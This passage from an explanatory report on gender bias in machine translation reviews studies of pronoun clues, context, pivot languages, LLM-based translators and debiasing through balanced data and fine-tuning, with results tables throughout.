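| Feminine article, gendered noun | 15.8% | 2.2% | 27.8% | 21.6% |
| Feminine article, noun with one form | 9.8% | 2.2% | 21.3% | 24.8% |
| Masculine article, gendered noun | 15.8% | 2.2% | 58.9% | 3.7% |
| Masculine article, noun with one form | 10.4% | 1.6% | 54.8% | 3.6% |

In the first row, "his" starts about 7 times as probable as "her", and the French sentence reduces this ratio to 1.3. In the third row, the French sentence raises the ratio from 7 to 16. The feminine clue changed the odds by a factor of more than 5 and the masculine clue by a factor of about 2, but "his" remained more probable in the first row because it started so far ahead. These figures are approximate because they are ratios of averages from two separate networks, but they are consistent with the model using the clue and the preference outweighing it.

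The gender clue was more likely to prevail with common nouns. When a feminine job title was frequent enough to remain a single token, "her" was more probable than "his" (31.5% vs. 23.2%), but when the title was split into four or more tokens, "his" was more probable (28.9% vs. 17.6%).

Wisniewski and colleagues also suggest why training doesn't strengthen the clue. "His" was twice as common as "her" in the training data, and a model can often predict it without using the French sentence. When it does, the error is small, and so is the resulting adjustment to the model. When the researchers ran one more training step on their test sentences, the encoder adjustments were only 65% to 77% as large for masculine subjects as for feminine ones. Most examples with a pronoun would therefore teach the model little about the connection between a French article and an English pronoun.

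They tested this by adding a penalty to the training loss whenever the model confused "his" and "her" or used "its" for either. Accuracy for feminine subjects rose from 33.1% to 35.3% with gendered nouns and from 31.9% to 35.1% with nouns that have one form, while accuracy for masculine subjects barely changed. These gains support the explanation, but most of the gap between masculine and feminine subjects remained, and the other penalties they tried did no better.

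### Does the previous sentence help?

Often the gender clue is in another sentence. In *Does Context Help Mitigate Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation?*, Gete and Etchegoyhen (2024) compared models that read one sentence at a time with models that also read the previous sentence. For each English sentence about a person's job, they checked whether the model gave the correct German or French translation a higher probability than a version with the opposite gender.

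| Person | German, one sentence | German, with context | French, one sentence | French, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, stereotypically female job | 17.3% | 56.0% | 21.3% | 49.3% |
| Woman, stereotypically male job | 18.0% | 40.0% | 8.7% | 30.9% |
| Man, stereotypically female job | 88.7% | 89.3% | 87.3% | 96.7% |
| Man, stereotypically male job | 97.3% | 93.3% | 97.3% | 97.3% |

Context raised the scores for women a great deal and lowered those for men little or not at all. It helped women most in stereotypically female jobs, so the gap between them and women in stereotypically male jobs widened in both languages. For women in stereotypically male jobs, the models still ranked the wrong form first most of the time. The models with context had also received extra training on TED talks, which may explain some of the improvement. But if that training had simply made feminine forms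 more probable, the scores for men would have fallen, and they mostly held steady.

Choosing between two finished translations is also easier than writing one. When the models wrote their own German translations, they produced a correct feminine form and no incorrect one in 22.9% of the sentences about women with context, compared with 4.9% without it.

Giving a model the previous sentence can help if that sentence reveals the person's gender, but otherwise it can increase the bias toward masculine forms. Gete and Etchegoyhen tested Basque–Spanish models on sentences from parliamentary debates where neither the sentence nor the one before it revealed the person's gender. Adding the previous sentence raised accuracy for men from 90% to 98% and lowered it for women from 10% to 2%. When they replaced the previous sentence with one from a TED talk, accuracy was 88% for men and 12% for women.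 The parliamentary sentence probably added words that the models associate with politics, a subject in which masculine forms predominate.

### Gender lost on the way through English

In all these cases the clue was available to the system, but some systems remove it during translation. Large collections of parallel text don't exist for every pair of languages, so a service may translate German into English and then the English into Italian. "Die Präsidentin", a female president, becomes "the president" in English, and the second step has to assign a gender in Italian without the clue.

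Kayser-Bril tested this with Google Translate in *Female historians and male nurses do not exist*, an article for the research organisation AlgorithmWatch (dated 2020 in the AI Incident Database's *Gender Biases in Google Translate*). He translated the masculine and feminine names of 11 occupations between German, Italian, Polish, Spanish and French, 440 translations in all. Google Translate got 182 of them wrong (41%), mostly by changing a feminine name to a masculine one. For example, the German "die Präsidentin", a female president, became the Italian "il presidente", a male one. It also made the opposite error, translating the German "der Krankenpfleger", a male nurse, as the French "l'infirmière", a female one.

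Google told Kayser-Bril that it used English as a "bridge" and that a noun's gender could get lost there. The error rate is consistent with that. If "der Krankenpfleger" and "die Krankenpflegerin" both become "the nurse", they get the same French translation, and one of them must be wrong. If this happened every time, and the target words always showed gender, half of the 440 translations would be wrong. Some target words, such as Italian "insegnante" (teacher), have one form for both genders and would be right either way. Gender was not always lost, since the Polish "kierowniczka" (female manager) stayed feminine in all four other languages. Kayser-Bril also notes that Google Translate sometimes did better with longer texts, where nearby words can preserve the gender.

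Translating through English could also explain some more recent errors. In *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?*, Google Translate preserved the gender in 66.8% of German sentences translated into Spanish and 52.0% of those translated into Italian. The study attributes such errors to bias in the models and their training data, since the German sentences mark gender clearly. In one sentence, a female manager fires a male cleaner "because she was mad". The German nouns show who was angry, but in English "she" could be either person. If a service still translated through English, it would be producing the Spanish or Italian from this ambiguous English sentence.

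Cabrera and Niehues (2023) tested the effect of the bridge language in *Gender Lost In Translation*. They trained three models on TED talks in ten languages. Each model had its own bridge language (English, German or Spanish), which was part of every pair it trained on, so none of the models saw French paired with Italian. Each then translated between French and Italian, both directly and through its bridge language. The table gives the share of gendered words that matched the correct form in a human translation. It covers sentences in which speakers describe themselves, such as "I felt alienated", which shows the speaker's gender in French and Italian but not in English.

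| Bridge language | Women, direct | Women, through the bridge | Men, direct | Men, through the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20.2% | 19.2% | 48.2% | 48.7% |
| German | 15.1% | 18.4% | 51.1% | 49.8% |
| Spanish | 23.8% | 29.4% | 50.6% | 45.7% |

Translating through Spanish preserved more feminine forms than translating through English, as expected, since Spanish adjectives usually show gender. German was no better than English, probably because many German adjectives and participles don't change with the speaker's gender in such sentences ("ich fühlte mich entfremdet" can be said by a man or a woman). Translating directly with the English-trained model barely helped, even though there was no intermediate English sentence. When a model learns French and Italian only through English, little in its training connects the feminine endings of the two languages.

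The test is small, with 64 sentences by women and 56 by men, each translated in two directions, one from French and one from Italian. When the sentence described someone other than the speaker, as in "my dad felt alienated", English kept the gender clue, and accuracy for women through English was 39.8%, compared with 19.2% when they spoke about themselves. Even through Spanish, women who spoke about themselves got the correct form much less often than men, so keeping the gender visible at every step reduced the masculine preference but did not remove it.

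## Do translators built on large language models choose differently?

A conventional translation system learns from pairs of translated sentences, whereas most of a large language model's training text comes without a translation. Comparing the two helps to test how much of the preference for masculine forms comes from the sentence pairs. If the preference came only from past translations, a model trained on few of them should not have it.

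### Learning to translate from ordinary text

The first and longest stage of training uses running text, such as web pages, most of it in one language at a time. The model predicts each word from the words before it. The loss has the same form as for a translation model, but without a source sentence:

L = −Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Training on an Italian news report that contains "il medico" makes a large language model slightly more likely to write the masculine phrase for a doctor in Italian, even if the report has no English translation. To get a translation, a user gives the model an instruction and an English sentence, and the model continues the text in Italian. It still has to choose between "il" and "la", and can draw on how often each form occurs in Italian and on what it has learned in either language about people who do that job.

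Running text also keeps evidence about a person's gender that is lost when sentence pairs are shuffled. In an Italian article about Elena Ruiz, her name and "la dottoressa" would often appear in the same training passage, so the model could learn that the noun's gender depends on the person. But a single test sentence doesn't come with that surrounding context.

Developers often add two further training stages. In continued pretraining, the model learns from more text, which may include parallel text. In instruction tuning, it learns from example requests with suitable responses, such as a request for an Italian translation followed by the translation.

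Ordinary and parallel text aren't completely separate. Some web pages show two languages side by side, and many pages in a single language are translations, often by machine. A language model therefore learns its Italian partly from translations, even if its training data doesn't include the source texts.

### One model at three stages

In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna and colleagues compared three models with the same design and 7 billion parameters each. Llama2 is a general-purpose language model from 2023. TowerBase is Llama2 after further training on a mixture of single-language and parallel text. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning on translation tasks. In 2024 its developers reported that it matched GPT-4 on several translation tests, but all three models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. They are useful because they show one model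 before and after each change in training.

The models translated WinoMT from English into Italian, following an instruction without example translations. Manna and colleagues also made a neutral version of the test by replacing "he" and "she" with "they", as in "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair." Either Italian form is then acceptable for the developer. They call the share of each form the model's Prior Bias, which for the masculine is

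Prior Bias = M / (M + F)

M and F are the numbers of masculine and feminine translations of the occupation. Translations in which the software found no gender don't count. A model that always used the masculine would score 100%. A score of 50% would mean no overall preference, but the model could still follow stereotypes.

The table also gives minimal pair accuracy, which credits a model only when it translates the occupation correctly with both "he" and "she".

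| Measure | Llama2 | TowerBase | TowerInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct gender, men | 80.8% | 78.4% | 72.9% |
| Correct gender, women | 23.3% | 22.6% | 52.0% |
| Correct gender, stereotypical half | 64.8% | 65.2% | 75.9% |
| Correct gender, anti-stereotypical half | 40.1% | 36.6% | 49.7% |
| Minimal pair accuracy | 13.1% | 12.3% | 36.7% |
| Prior Bias, masculine | 85.3% | 85.6% | 75.2% |

Llama2 already used the masculine for 85.3% of the neutral sentences before Tower's developers added their parallel text. The parallel text barely changed that figure or the accuracy for women, although earlier work had found that it improved translation quality in general. Instruction tuning lowered the masculine share by ten percentage points and more than doubled accuracy for women.

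A model can therefore learn a masculine default mainly from ordinary text. This fits the finding by Conti and colleagues that speech translation models still favoured masculine forms when they had no information from the audio.

The result doesn't rule out parallel text as the source of the preference in conventional systems such as OPUS-MT, which must learn it mainly from sentence pairs. Text written in Italian and text translated into Italian share a grammar and many conventions, so a system could learn a similar preference from either.

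The experiment can't isolate the effect of parallel text, because TowerBase's additional training mixed it with single-language text and the effects of the two could have offset each other. The instruction tuning may also have supplied more parallel text, since its translation tasks presumably contained translations. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of Llama2 on equal amounts of additional text, one with parallel text and one without.

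### A weaker default with the stereotypes intact

TowerInstruct could have become more accurate for women by using more feminine forms everywhere or by responding more strongly to the pronoun. The neutral sentences, which use "they", help estimate both effects. In those sentences, the odds of a feminine form were about 1 to 6 for Llama2 and 1 to 3 for TowerInstruct. With "she", they rose to about 1 to 3 for Llama2 and 3 to 2 for TowerInstruct. Changing "they" to "she" therefore multiplied the odds by about 2 for Llama2 and 4.5 for TowerInstruct.

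These estimates come from counts of finished translations, and they assume that the software failed to find a gender equally often for men and women. They suggest that instruction tuning weakened the default and strengthened the effect of the clue. Minimal pair accuracy supports the stronger effect of the clue. A system that ignored the pronoun and chose either gender with equal probability for each sentence would get both versions right 25% of the time, so more frequent feminine forms alone can't explain TowerInstruct's 36.7%.

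The largest change was for stereotypically male jobs. Assuming these made up half of the pairs, TowerBase translated both versions correctly for about 6% of them and TowerInstruct for about 36%. For stereotypically female jobs, the figure rose from 19% to 37%.

Instruction tuning did much less to reduce stereotyping. The gap in accuracy between the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical halves was 24.7 percentage points for Llama2, 28.6 for TowerBase and 26.2 for TowerInstruct. From Llama2 to TowerInstruct, the gap narrowed for women, from 29.6 to 24.5 points, but widened for men, from 20.0 to 28.1. TowerInstruct used a feminine form for a housekeeper more often, and so made more mistakes when the housekeeper was a man. Pikuliak and colleagues saw a similar pattern among conventional systems, where those with a weaker masculine default tended to show more stereotyping.

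Manna and colleagues also measured how much attention the models gave to "she" when writing the Italian noun for the person it referred to, using 195 pairs that each model had translated correctly. In the most responsive attention head, the weight rose from 0.11 in Llama2 to 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. It was no higher than 0.04 when the model translated the noun for the other person in the sentence, so the weight depended on which person the noun described.

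Most of that increase came with the additional text, but the translations improved only after instruction tuning. Manna and colleagues suggest that the model learned to find the clue from the additional text and to use it from instruction tuning. This is plausible but unproven, since they did not test whether altering the attention weights changed the translations.

TowerInstruct did not clearly outperform conventional systems on the same test. Its minimal pair accuracy was between that of NLLB-200 (30.2%) and mBART (38.5%). It was more accurate than mBART for women (52.0% versus 46.5%) but less accurate for men (72.9% versus 83.2%). The comparison covers one language pair. The software also failed to identify a gender in 9% to 13% of the language models' translations, and the accuracy scores count these as errors. TowerInstruct was prompted in the format used to tune it, which may have given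 it an advantage over the other two language models.

A correct overall count can hide odd choices within a sentence. *ConGA* used mBART and TowerInstruct to translate English sentences from talks. In one, the speaker tells somebody "you're still dry, you're just being nice". The Italian has the feminine "asciutta" for "dry" and the masculine "bravo" for "nice", though both describe the same person.

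### Does tuning change the default in newer models?

A newer model shows a similar shift in a different task. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, studied the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, whose developers release its training data and a copy of the model after each training stage. Using prompts that didn't state the worker's gender, they had the copies write 9,600 short English stories about workers in 15 occupations. A second model classified each main character as male, female or neither. On stories where the gender was known, its label matched 90.5% of the time.

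After instruction tuning, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times those in the original model. They rose to 2.77 times after training on preferred and rejected answers, and to 3.14 times after training on tasks with automatically checkable answers. The final model showed a larger share of women in most occupations than US employment statistics show, except in those most dominated by men. The differences between occupations persisted, as they did in TowerInstruct.

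The text used for instruction tuning doesn't explain the shift. It had only 7.7% more female words than male ones, a surplus Gadhia and colleagues conclude is too small to account for the effect, and in most of the 15 occupations the people it mentioned were predominantly male. Counts of gendered words in the training text may therefore be a poor guide to a tuned language model's choices, even if they explain much of what a conventional translation system does.

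The writer of an English story about an engineer can make the character a woman and call her "she", so the story needs no generic masculine. An Italian translation has to use a masculine or feminine form of the noun, and convention favours the masculine. A model that prefers female characters in English stories could therefore still prefer masculine nouns in Italian translations, but Gadhia and colleagues did not test translation.

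*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, a recent study, reports that systems still systematically preferred masculine forms when translating from Basque. Manna and colleagues give two ChatGPT translations from September 2025 in which the Italian contradicts the English pronoun. A male housekeeper becomes the feminine "la governante", and a female farmer becomes the masculine "il contadino". Two examples can't show how often this happened.

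### Asking for a particular gender

Language models accept instructions, so a user who knows a person's gender can state it in the prompt. *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a prompt that lists every person in the source sentence with "he/him" or "she/her". For a sentence about a doctor and a nurse, the user could request a female doctor and a male nurse. The method was designed for Llama 2 70B Chat and GPT-3.5 and requires no retraining.

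A user who doesn't know a person's gender can ask a large language model for both masculine and feminine translations. Sánchez and colleagues gave the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 eight English sentences, each with a masculine and a feminine translation, and then asked it to translate new sentences both ways. When scored against feminine references, its feminine translations beat NLLB's single translations by more than 10 BLEU points on average. The model could evidently produce good feminine translations when asked.

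Requests for a feminine version caused errors when the source already stated a gender. Both versions should have kept that gender.

| Target language | NLLB | Llama 2, one version | Llama 2, masculine version | Llama 2, feminine version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 66.4% | 67.8% | 70.6% | 52.4% |
| Spanish | 52.5% | 50.0% | 49.4% | 34.2% |
| Italian | 46.2% | 45.4% | 46.5% | 38.9% |
| Russian | 36.6% | 39.5% | 38.1% | 36.9% |

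(Percentages show how often the translated noun had the correct gender.)

In Spanish, asking for a feminine version lowered accuracy by almost 16 points compared with an ordinary request. Sánchez and colleagues argue that the model doesn't switch genders mechanically, because its masculine and feminine versions of FLORES scored nearly the same on average (41.0 and 39.6 BLEU). But FLORES contains few words for people, so even a model that switched the gender of them all might lose little BLEU. The accuracy figures also leave out sentences for which the model returned only one version or none.

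Vanmassenhove tested GPT-3.5 on 50 English sentences, first asking for an Italian translation and then for all the gender alternatives. When asked only for a translation, the model left out at least one valid alternative for 43 sentences and made gender errors in two others. When asked for alternatives, it produced a complete and correct set for 16 sentences, but it omitted valid alternatives for 25 and made gender errors in 17 (some sentences had both problems). All the missing alternatives were feminine.

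Some errors came from changing the person described instead of the grammatical gender. For a sentence about the speaker's mother, GPT-3.5 also produced versions about a father, a brother and a sister. For "I'm a psychiatrist", it correctly gave "uno psichiatra" and "una psichiatra", then added two versions about a gynaecologist. The model evidently responded to the request for variation, but it did not reliably identify which words could vary.

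More recent models can make similar mistakes when a language has no established feminine form. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) examines a test set for which Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote a masculine and a feminine version of each translation. Only 86.75% of the Icelandic pairs passed an automatic check that the two versions differed only in gender, the lowest figure for any of the languages. For a writer, the model invented a feminine noun. For a nuclear power plant operator, it invented a name for the occupation and used it in both versions, adding "(fem.)" to the feminine one. Icelandic normally uses masculine agreement with a masculine noun whatever the person's gender, so the test required a contrast that the language doesn't always make.

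Gender instructions have also reached commercial products. Microsoft's *Azure Translator API Version 2026‑06‑06 (GA)* (2026) announced gender controls for translations by language models. Its code example sets the gender to "female" for the Spanish translation of an English text that already calls a doctor "she". The setting helps only when the developer knows the person's gender.

### What runs the translation services now

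The three best-known services now use different mixtures of old and new technology. DeepL has moved furthest, running its translator on its own large language model and no longer offering its older "Classic" model on any platform. According to DeepL's *FAQ Classic model sunset*, developers' requests moved to the new model between 27 May and 15 June 2026, and the website's model menu was due to disappear on 30 June.

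DeepL's model also learns from more than ordinary text. The company says the model draws on more than seven years of proprietary data tuned for translation and content creation. If that data includes many human translations, translators' choices could still directly affect the model's output.

The model behind Google Translate depends on where and how a person uses the service. The Gemini upgrade that Yao announced in December 2025 began in the United States and India, for translation between English and nearly 20 languages. The whole service covers about 250 languages (Yao, 2026, *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*). 9to5Google's *Google Translate adding model picker for ‘Advanced’ or ‘Fast’ translations* describes a menu in which "Advanced" is the default but supports only some languages. Business customers of Google Cloud's *Translate text* service can choose a conventional neural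 system, a language model specialised for translation, or Gemini.

Azure Translator, Microsoft's service for developers, still uses conventional neural translation by default and offers large language models such as GPT-5.4 as an option (Microsoft, 2026). The explanation based on sentence pairs is therefore still directly relevant to Azure Translator, but it may cover only part of what happens in DeepL or in Google's Gemini translations.

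These changes make older test results hard to apply. DeepL upgraded its newer model in April 2025, November 2025 and March 2026, and planned another upgrade for June, so tests from early 2025 were run on a model that users no longer get. A result for "Google Translate" may depend on the language, the country and the menu setting. No published study appears to have measured gender choices in DeepL since the June 2026 change or in Azure's GPT-5.4 option, or to have compared gender choices in Google's Gemini translations with those in its older ones.

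石井 (2026) reported in *日本！Gemini統合「Google 翻訳」展開拡大【Android】*, a September post on the Japanese blog Jetstream, that Android users in Japan could switch between a Gemini-based "Advanced" model and a "Classic" one. A researcher could easily compare the two by entering the same gender-ambiguous sentences under both settings and counting the masculine and feminine translations.

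## Does rebalancing the training examples remove the preference?

If past translations produce the preference for one gendered form, changing those translations should change the preference. Researchers have tried this by selecting text with equal numbers of women and men, adding gender-swapped copies of existing sentences, or briefly retraining a finished model on a small balanced set. The last method, called fine-tuning, often uses text prepared by one of the other two.

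### Equal numbers of women and men

Costa-jussà and de Jorge built their balanced collection of biographies from Wikipedia. Software extracted biographies that exist in both English and Spanish, paired the sentences that translate each other, and classified each biography as about a woman or a man. This produced about 27,000 sentences from biographies of women and 47,000 from biographies of men. The researchers then removed sentences about men until the two groups were the same size, which left 54,000 sentences.

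They took an English–Spanish model trained on 2 million Europarl sentence pairs, added the biographies to its training, and tested the result on WinoMT.

| Training text | BLEU | Correct gender, all | Stereotypical half | Anti-stereotypical half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europarl | 26.9 | 46.6% | 53.5% | 44.3% |
| Europarl and biographies together | 28.4 | 47.3% | 56.2% | 39.0% |
| Europarl, then biographies | 27.5 | 48.3% | 59.3% | 43.1% |
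| Europarl, then both together | 28.7 | 49.8% | 66.3% | 44.5% |

The last model was the most accurate overall, but almost all of its improvement came from sentences that fit a stereotype. For example, it became much better at translating sentences about female nurses but didn't improve on those about female mechanics. The accuracy gap between sentences that fit a stereotype and those that didn't grew from 9 to 22 percentage points.

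One possible reason is that equal totals for women and men don't balance their shares within each occupation. Costa-jussà and de Jorge say the next step would be to give both genders the same mix of professions, which swapping could achieve.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of balance, though. The second and fourth models learned from the same text but differ by 10 points on the stereotypical half, so the order and settings of training evidently mattered too.

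### Swapping the gender of a sentence

Making the doctor female in the English sentence "The doctor finished his work" only requires changing "his" to "her". French and Spanish need more changes. *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation* (Naik, Rarrick and Chowdhary, 2023) gives the example of "Le soldat allemand est très content" (the German soldier is very happy). If the soldier is female, four of the six words change, giving "La soldate allemande est très contente".

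The software also has to leave some words alone. In "El médico cansado llamó al paciente enfermo" (the tired doctor called the sick patient), "cansado" must become "cansada" if the doctor is changed to a woman, but "enfermo" must stay the same because it describes the patient. Spanish participles match the subject's gender in "fue invitada" (she was invited) but not in "ha terminado" (she has finished). A program that replaced every masculine ending would wrongly change "enfermo" and "terminado".

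Naik and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, used this procedure:

1. Select short English sentences that contain one gendered pronoun, one occupation and no proper names.
2. Replace the English pronoun with its counterpart.
3. Analyse the grammar of the translation and mark the noun for the occupation.
4. Use a statistical model to find the other words that have to agree with that noun.
5. Take the new nouns and articles from a dictionary, generate most of the adjectives with another model, and repair contractions such as Spanish "del".

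The fine-tuning data included the original sentences alongside the swapped ones, so each occupation appeared equally often with each gender in otherwise identical sentences. Fine-tuning used about 400 sentence pairs for Spanish and 1,000 each for French and Italian, while the original models were trained on 35 million to 135 million. Accuracy on WinoMT rose from 55.8% to 77.2% in Spanish, from 53.5% to 70.6% in French and from 41.2% to 57.3% in Italian. BLEU fell by no more than 0.3 points on any test set.

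Naik and colleagues tried a simpler method, in which they swapped only the English and had an existing system translate the result. This produced worse data, possibly because the existing system had the bias they were trying to remove.

### Retraining on 388 sentences

In *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, Saunders and Byrne (2020) wrote new sentences instead of swapping genders in real text. They put each of 194 occupations into "The [profession] finished his work" and "The [profession] finished her work", which gave 388 English sentences. A translation system drafted German, Spanish and Hebrew versions, and the researchers checked them by hand. Fine-tuning on the set took minutes on a single graphics processor.

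The table compares this set with a much larger one, in which software swapped the English words and the original model translated the new sentences. Accuracy is the share of WinoMT translations with the correct gender.

| Version | German BLEU | German accuracy | Spanish BLEU | Spanish accuracy | Hebrew BLEU | Hebrew accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.7 | 60.1% | 27.8 | 49.6% | 23.8 | 51.3% |
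| Original and machine-swapped sentences | 42.5 | 64.0% | 27.7 | 52.8% | 23.8 | 48.3% |
| 388 sentences, stopped early | 40.8 | 78.3% | 26.7 | 68.6% | 22.9 | 65.7% |
| 388 sentences, longer training | 36.5 | 85.3% | 25.3 | 72.4% | 22.5 | 72.6% |
| 388 sentences with a penalty | 42.2 | 74.2% | 27.2 | 67.8% | 23.3 | 65.2% |
| Original translations with gender rescored | 42.5 | 81.7% | 27.7 | 68.4% | 23.6 | 63.8% |

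The hand-made set raised accuracy by 14 to 19 percentage points even when training stopped early. But the model became worse at translating ordinary text, and longer training lowered its score in German by 6 BLEU points. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. When every training example is about someone finishing their work, training adjusts the model's parameters to suit that sentence, including parameters used to translate everything else.

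Saunders and Byrne limited the damage in two ways. The first, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the training loss:

L′ = L + λ Σ Fⱼ(θⱼ − θⱼᴮ)²

Here θⱼ is the current value of a parameter and θⱼᴮ is its value in the original model. Fⱼ estimates how important the parameter is for the original task, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Moving a parameter by 0.1 adds 0.1λ to the loss if its importance is 10, but only 0.001λ if its importance is 0.1. Training therefore mainly changes the parameters that matter least for other sentences. The penalty kept the drop in BLEU to between 0.5 and 0.6 points while preserving most of the gain in gender accuracy.

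The second method uses both models. The original model translates the sentence, and the fine-tuned model picks the best among versions of that translation that differ only in gender, much as in the later search for gender variants by Saunders and colleagues. This works even on the output of a commercial service whose model is inaccessible. Applied to Google Translate's older WinoMT translations, it raised accuracy from 59.4% to 80.0% in German and from 53.1% to 68.9% in Spanish. Naik and colleagues later found a simpler remedy for forgetting, mixing a few hundred random sentences from the original training data into the hand-made set.

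Another of Saunders and Byrne's comparisons bears on whether biased output can spread through training data. They fine-tuned one model on existing sentence pairs with gendered English words, and another on the same English sentences paired with machine translations. The gap in accuracy (F1) in favour of men was larger with the machine translations in all three languages: 20.0 against 15.9 in German, 31.6 against 24.3 in Spanish, and 23.0 against 12.2 in Hebrew. The English sentences were identical, so the difference came from the translations.

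### What did the fine-tuned models learn?

These results show that changing a tiny number of examples can greatly change a model's gender choices, but they don't show that the preference has gone. Every sentence in the hand-made set contains "his" or "her", so a model can reduce its training loss by following the pronoun more closely, without changing what it does when there is no pronoun.

Saunders and Byrne also trained on a version of the set without the occupations that appear in WinoMT. Accuracy still rose by 11 points in German, 14 in Spanish and 5 in Hebrew. The model may have generalized a more balanced treatment of gender from some occupations to others, or it may have learned to rely more on pronouns, which would help with any occupation.

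Both teams limited their work to sentences that state the gender. Saunders and Byrne say that a translation of "The doctor had been busy", which doesn't state it, would probably use the masculine by convention. Staliūnaitė and colleagues later tested models debiased with a different method. When the source didn't specify a gender, these models often still assigned nearly all the probability to one.

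Some of the higher scores may also come from models applying the pronoun's gender to everyone in the sentence. One WinoMT sentence describes a hairdresser who shouted at a driver "because she crashed the car". Naik and colleagues' original French model made both people men, and their fine-tuned models made both women. WinoMT checks only the driver's gender, so it counts the fine-tuned models' translations as correct. A system that gave every person in a sentence the pronoun's gender would score 100%.

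Training on the swapped data also introduced a new mistake in the French model. In that sentence it translated "she" as "il" ("he"), although it had translated the driver as a woman. The swapping software always changed the English pronoun but sometimes missed the French one, so some training examples paired "she" with "il". The Spanish and Italian models didn't make this mistake, probably because those languages often leave the subject pronoun out.

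In *Gender Bias Mitigation for NMT Involving Genderless Languages*, Corral and Saralegi (2022) measured how well such training carries over to other sentences. They translated into Spanish from Basque, in which a name or a word like "mother" is the only clue to a person's gender. They fine-tuned one model on sentences generated from 27 templates, such as "Mikel wants to be a nurse", and another on about 84,000 opening sentences from Wikipedia biographies, half of them about women. Both training sets also included ordinary text to keep the models from forgetting what they had already learned. The table shows how often each model gave an occupation the wrong gender.

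| Test sentences | Original model | After templates | After biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| New templates with one person, women | 47.3% | 2.8% | 40.1% |
| New templates with one person, men | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| New templates with two people, women | 50.7% | 16.6% | 49.2% |
| New templates with two people, men | 6.2% | 23.7% | 7.0% |
| Wikipedia, women | 26.0% | 24.7% | 15.8% |
| Wikipedia, men | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

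Training on templates almost eliminated errors in sentences similar to the templates but barely helped with Wikipedia, where many of the remaining errors involved foreign names. Training on biographies helped more with Wikipedia but little elsewhere. When a sentence named two people, the model trained on templates often gave both the same gender, so it made more errors about men than the original model did. Training on templates with two people and adding gender labels to the names removed those errors in the test.

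### Clean the corpus or retrain the model?

In its 2019 ethics guidelines, a European expert group recommended that developers deal with bias in data before they train a system. Saunders and Byrne object that this assumes the source of the bias is obvious and easy to adjust. They propose training on all the data and then correcting the finished model.

The time needed to check training data by hand is a strong argument for their approach. A collection of 17.2 million English–German sentence pairs contains more than 34 million sentences. At five seconds each, one person would need about five and a half years without a break to check them all.

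Researchers have tested automatic cleaning on a collection of that size. They balanced the gendered English words by removing sentences or duplicating them, or added copies with the gender swapped by machine, and trained a new model each time. All three models translated worse than the original. Duplication improved gender accuracy most, by about 3% of its original value, but lowered the BLEU score by about 5%. Removal reduced the score by 4.5 BLEU points, and the resulting model produced seven masculine forms on WinoMT for every feminine one. Fine-tuning the original model on the 388 sentences raised accuracy by 18 percentage points and took less than a minute.

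This result supports fine-tuning as the better practical choice, but the experiment was a weak test of clean data. The software balanced words like "he" and "daughter" on the English side but ignored sentences such as "engineers say", which becomes the masculine "Ingenieure sagen" in German. These are the examples that teach a model what to do when English leaves the gender open. The swapped copies also came from a biased translator, and similar copies gave weak results when Saunders and Byrne used them for fine-tuning. The poor quality of the copies may therefore explain more of the result than the stage at which the model received them. None of these experiments involved training a full model from scratch on carefully swapped translations.

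Fine-tuning also corrects mainly what its examples cover. Sentences about people finishing their work don't describe anyone as emotional or beautiful, or as raising children. Developers also have to prepare suitable examples for every target language.

A more basic objection to both approaches is that balancing the text makes it less accurate if it correctly reflects who does which job. In a sample of the English–German data, however, the masculine "Arzt" (doctor) was 38 times as common as the feminine form, while women made up 45.5% of doctors in Germany in 2014. The generic masculine accounts for some of that difference, but the text clearly doesn't reflect how many doctors are women. In the University of Cambridge's *A new approach to addressing gender bias in machine translation*, Saunders says that less biased translation alone probably won't break stereotypes but may make people more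 aware of them.

### Does fine-tuning work on newer models?

Recent studies still find large gains from targeted training. *Translate With Care* (2025) reports that fine-tuning mBART-50, a conventional multilingual model, on 1,810 examples largely resolved its gender errors when translating from languages without gendered pronouns. The test included titles and roles that were absent from the training examples.

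Garcia Estrada, Mash and colleagues (2026) trained two language models of 7 billion parameters to identify the people in a sentence and the clues to their gender before translating (*Linguistic Knowledge-Infused Fine-Tuning for Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*). For English into Spanish, gender accuracy rose by 15 percentage points and the gap between the genders shrank by 27. This method teaches a model to use clues, so it offers little evidence about what happens when there are none. *Mitigating Gender Bias in English to Romanian Machine Translation* (2026) reports a gain of more than 40 points from a system that adds gender labels to the English before translating.

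Forgetting remains a problem, even with the older remedy, elastic weight consolidation. Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a million ordinary Spanish–English sentence pairs. Its average score on tests of general ability fell by 11.0 points without the penalty and by only 1.7 with it. Yet even with the penalty, the model followed instructions on grammatical gender about as poorly as it did after standard fine-tuning, a loss that a developer who checked only general ability would miss. Only adding examples of such instructions preserved the skill, and the benefit didn't extend to instructions with new wording.

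These models are much smaller than those behind the leading services. The studies show that fine-tuning can still change gender choices in language models, but they don't test whether balanced data would remove the default from a system like Gemini.

### Why a perfect balance still gives one form

Suppose a developer balanced the data by giving each English sentence about a doctor both a masculine and a feminine Spanish translation, so that the model's split between "el" and "la" moved from 85/15 to 50/50. The swapping methods above don't do this, because they also change the English pronoun.

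A system that returns the most probable translation still has to return either the masculine or the feminine one, even if both have exactly the same probability. In a tie, it needs an arbitrary rule, such as taking the word that comes first in its vocabulary, so the same sentence will get the same gender every time.

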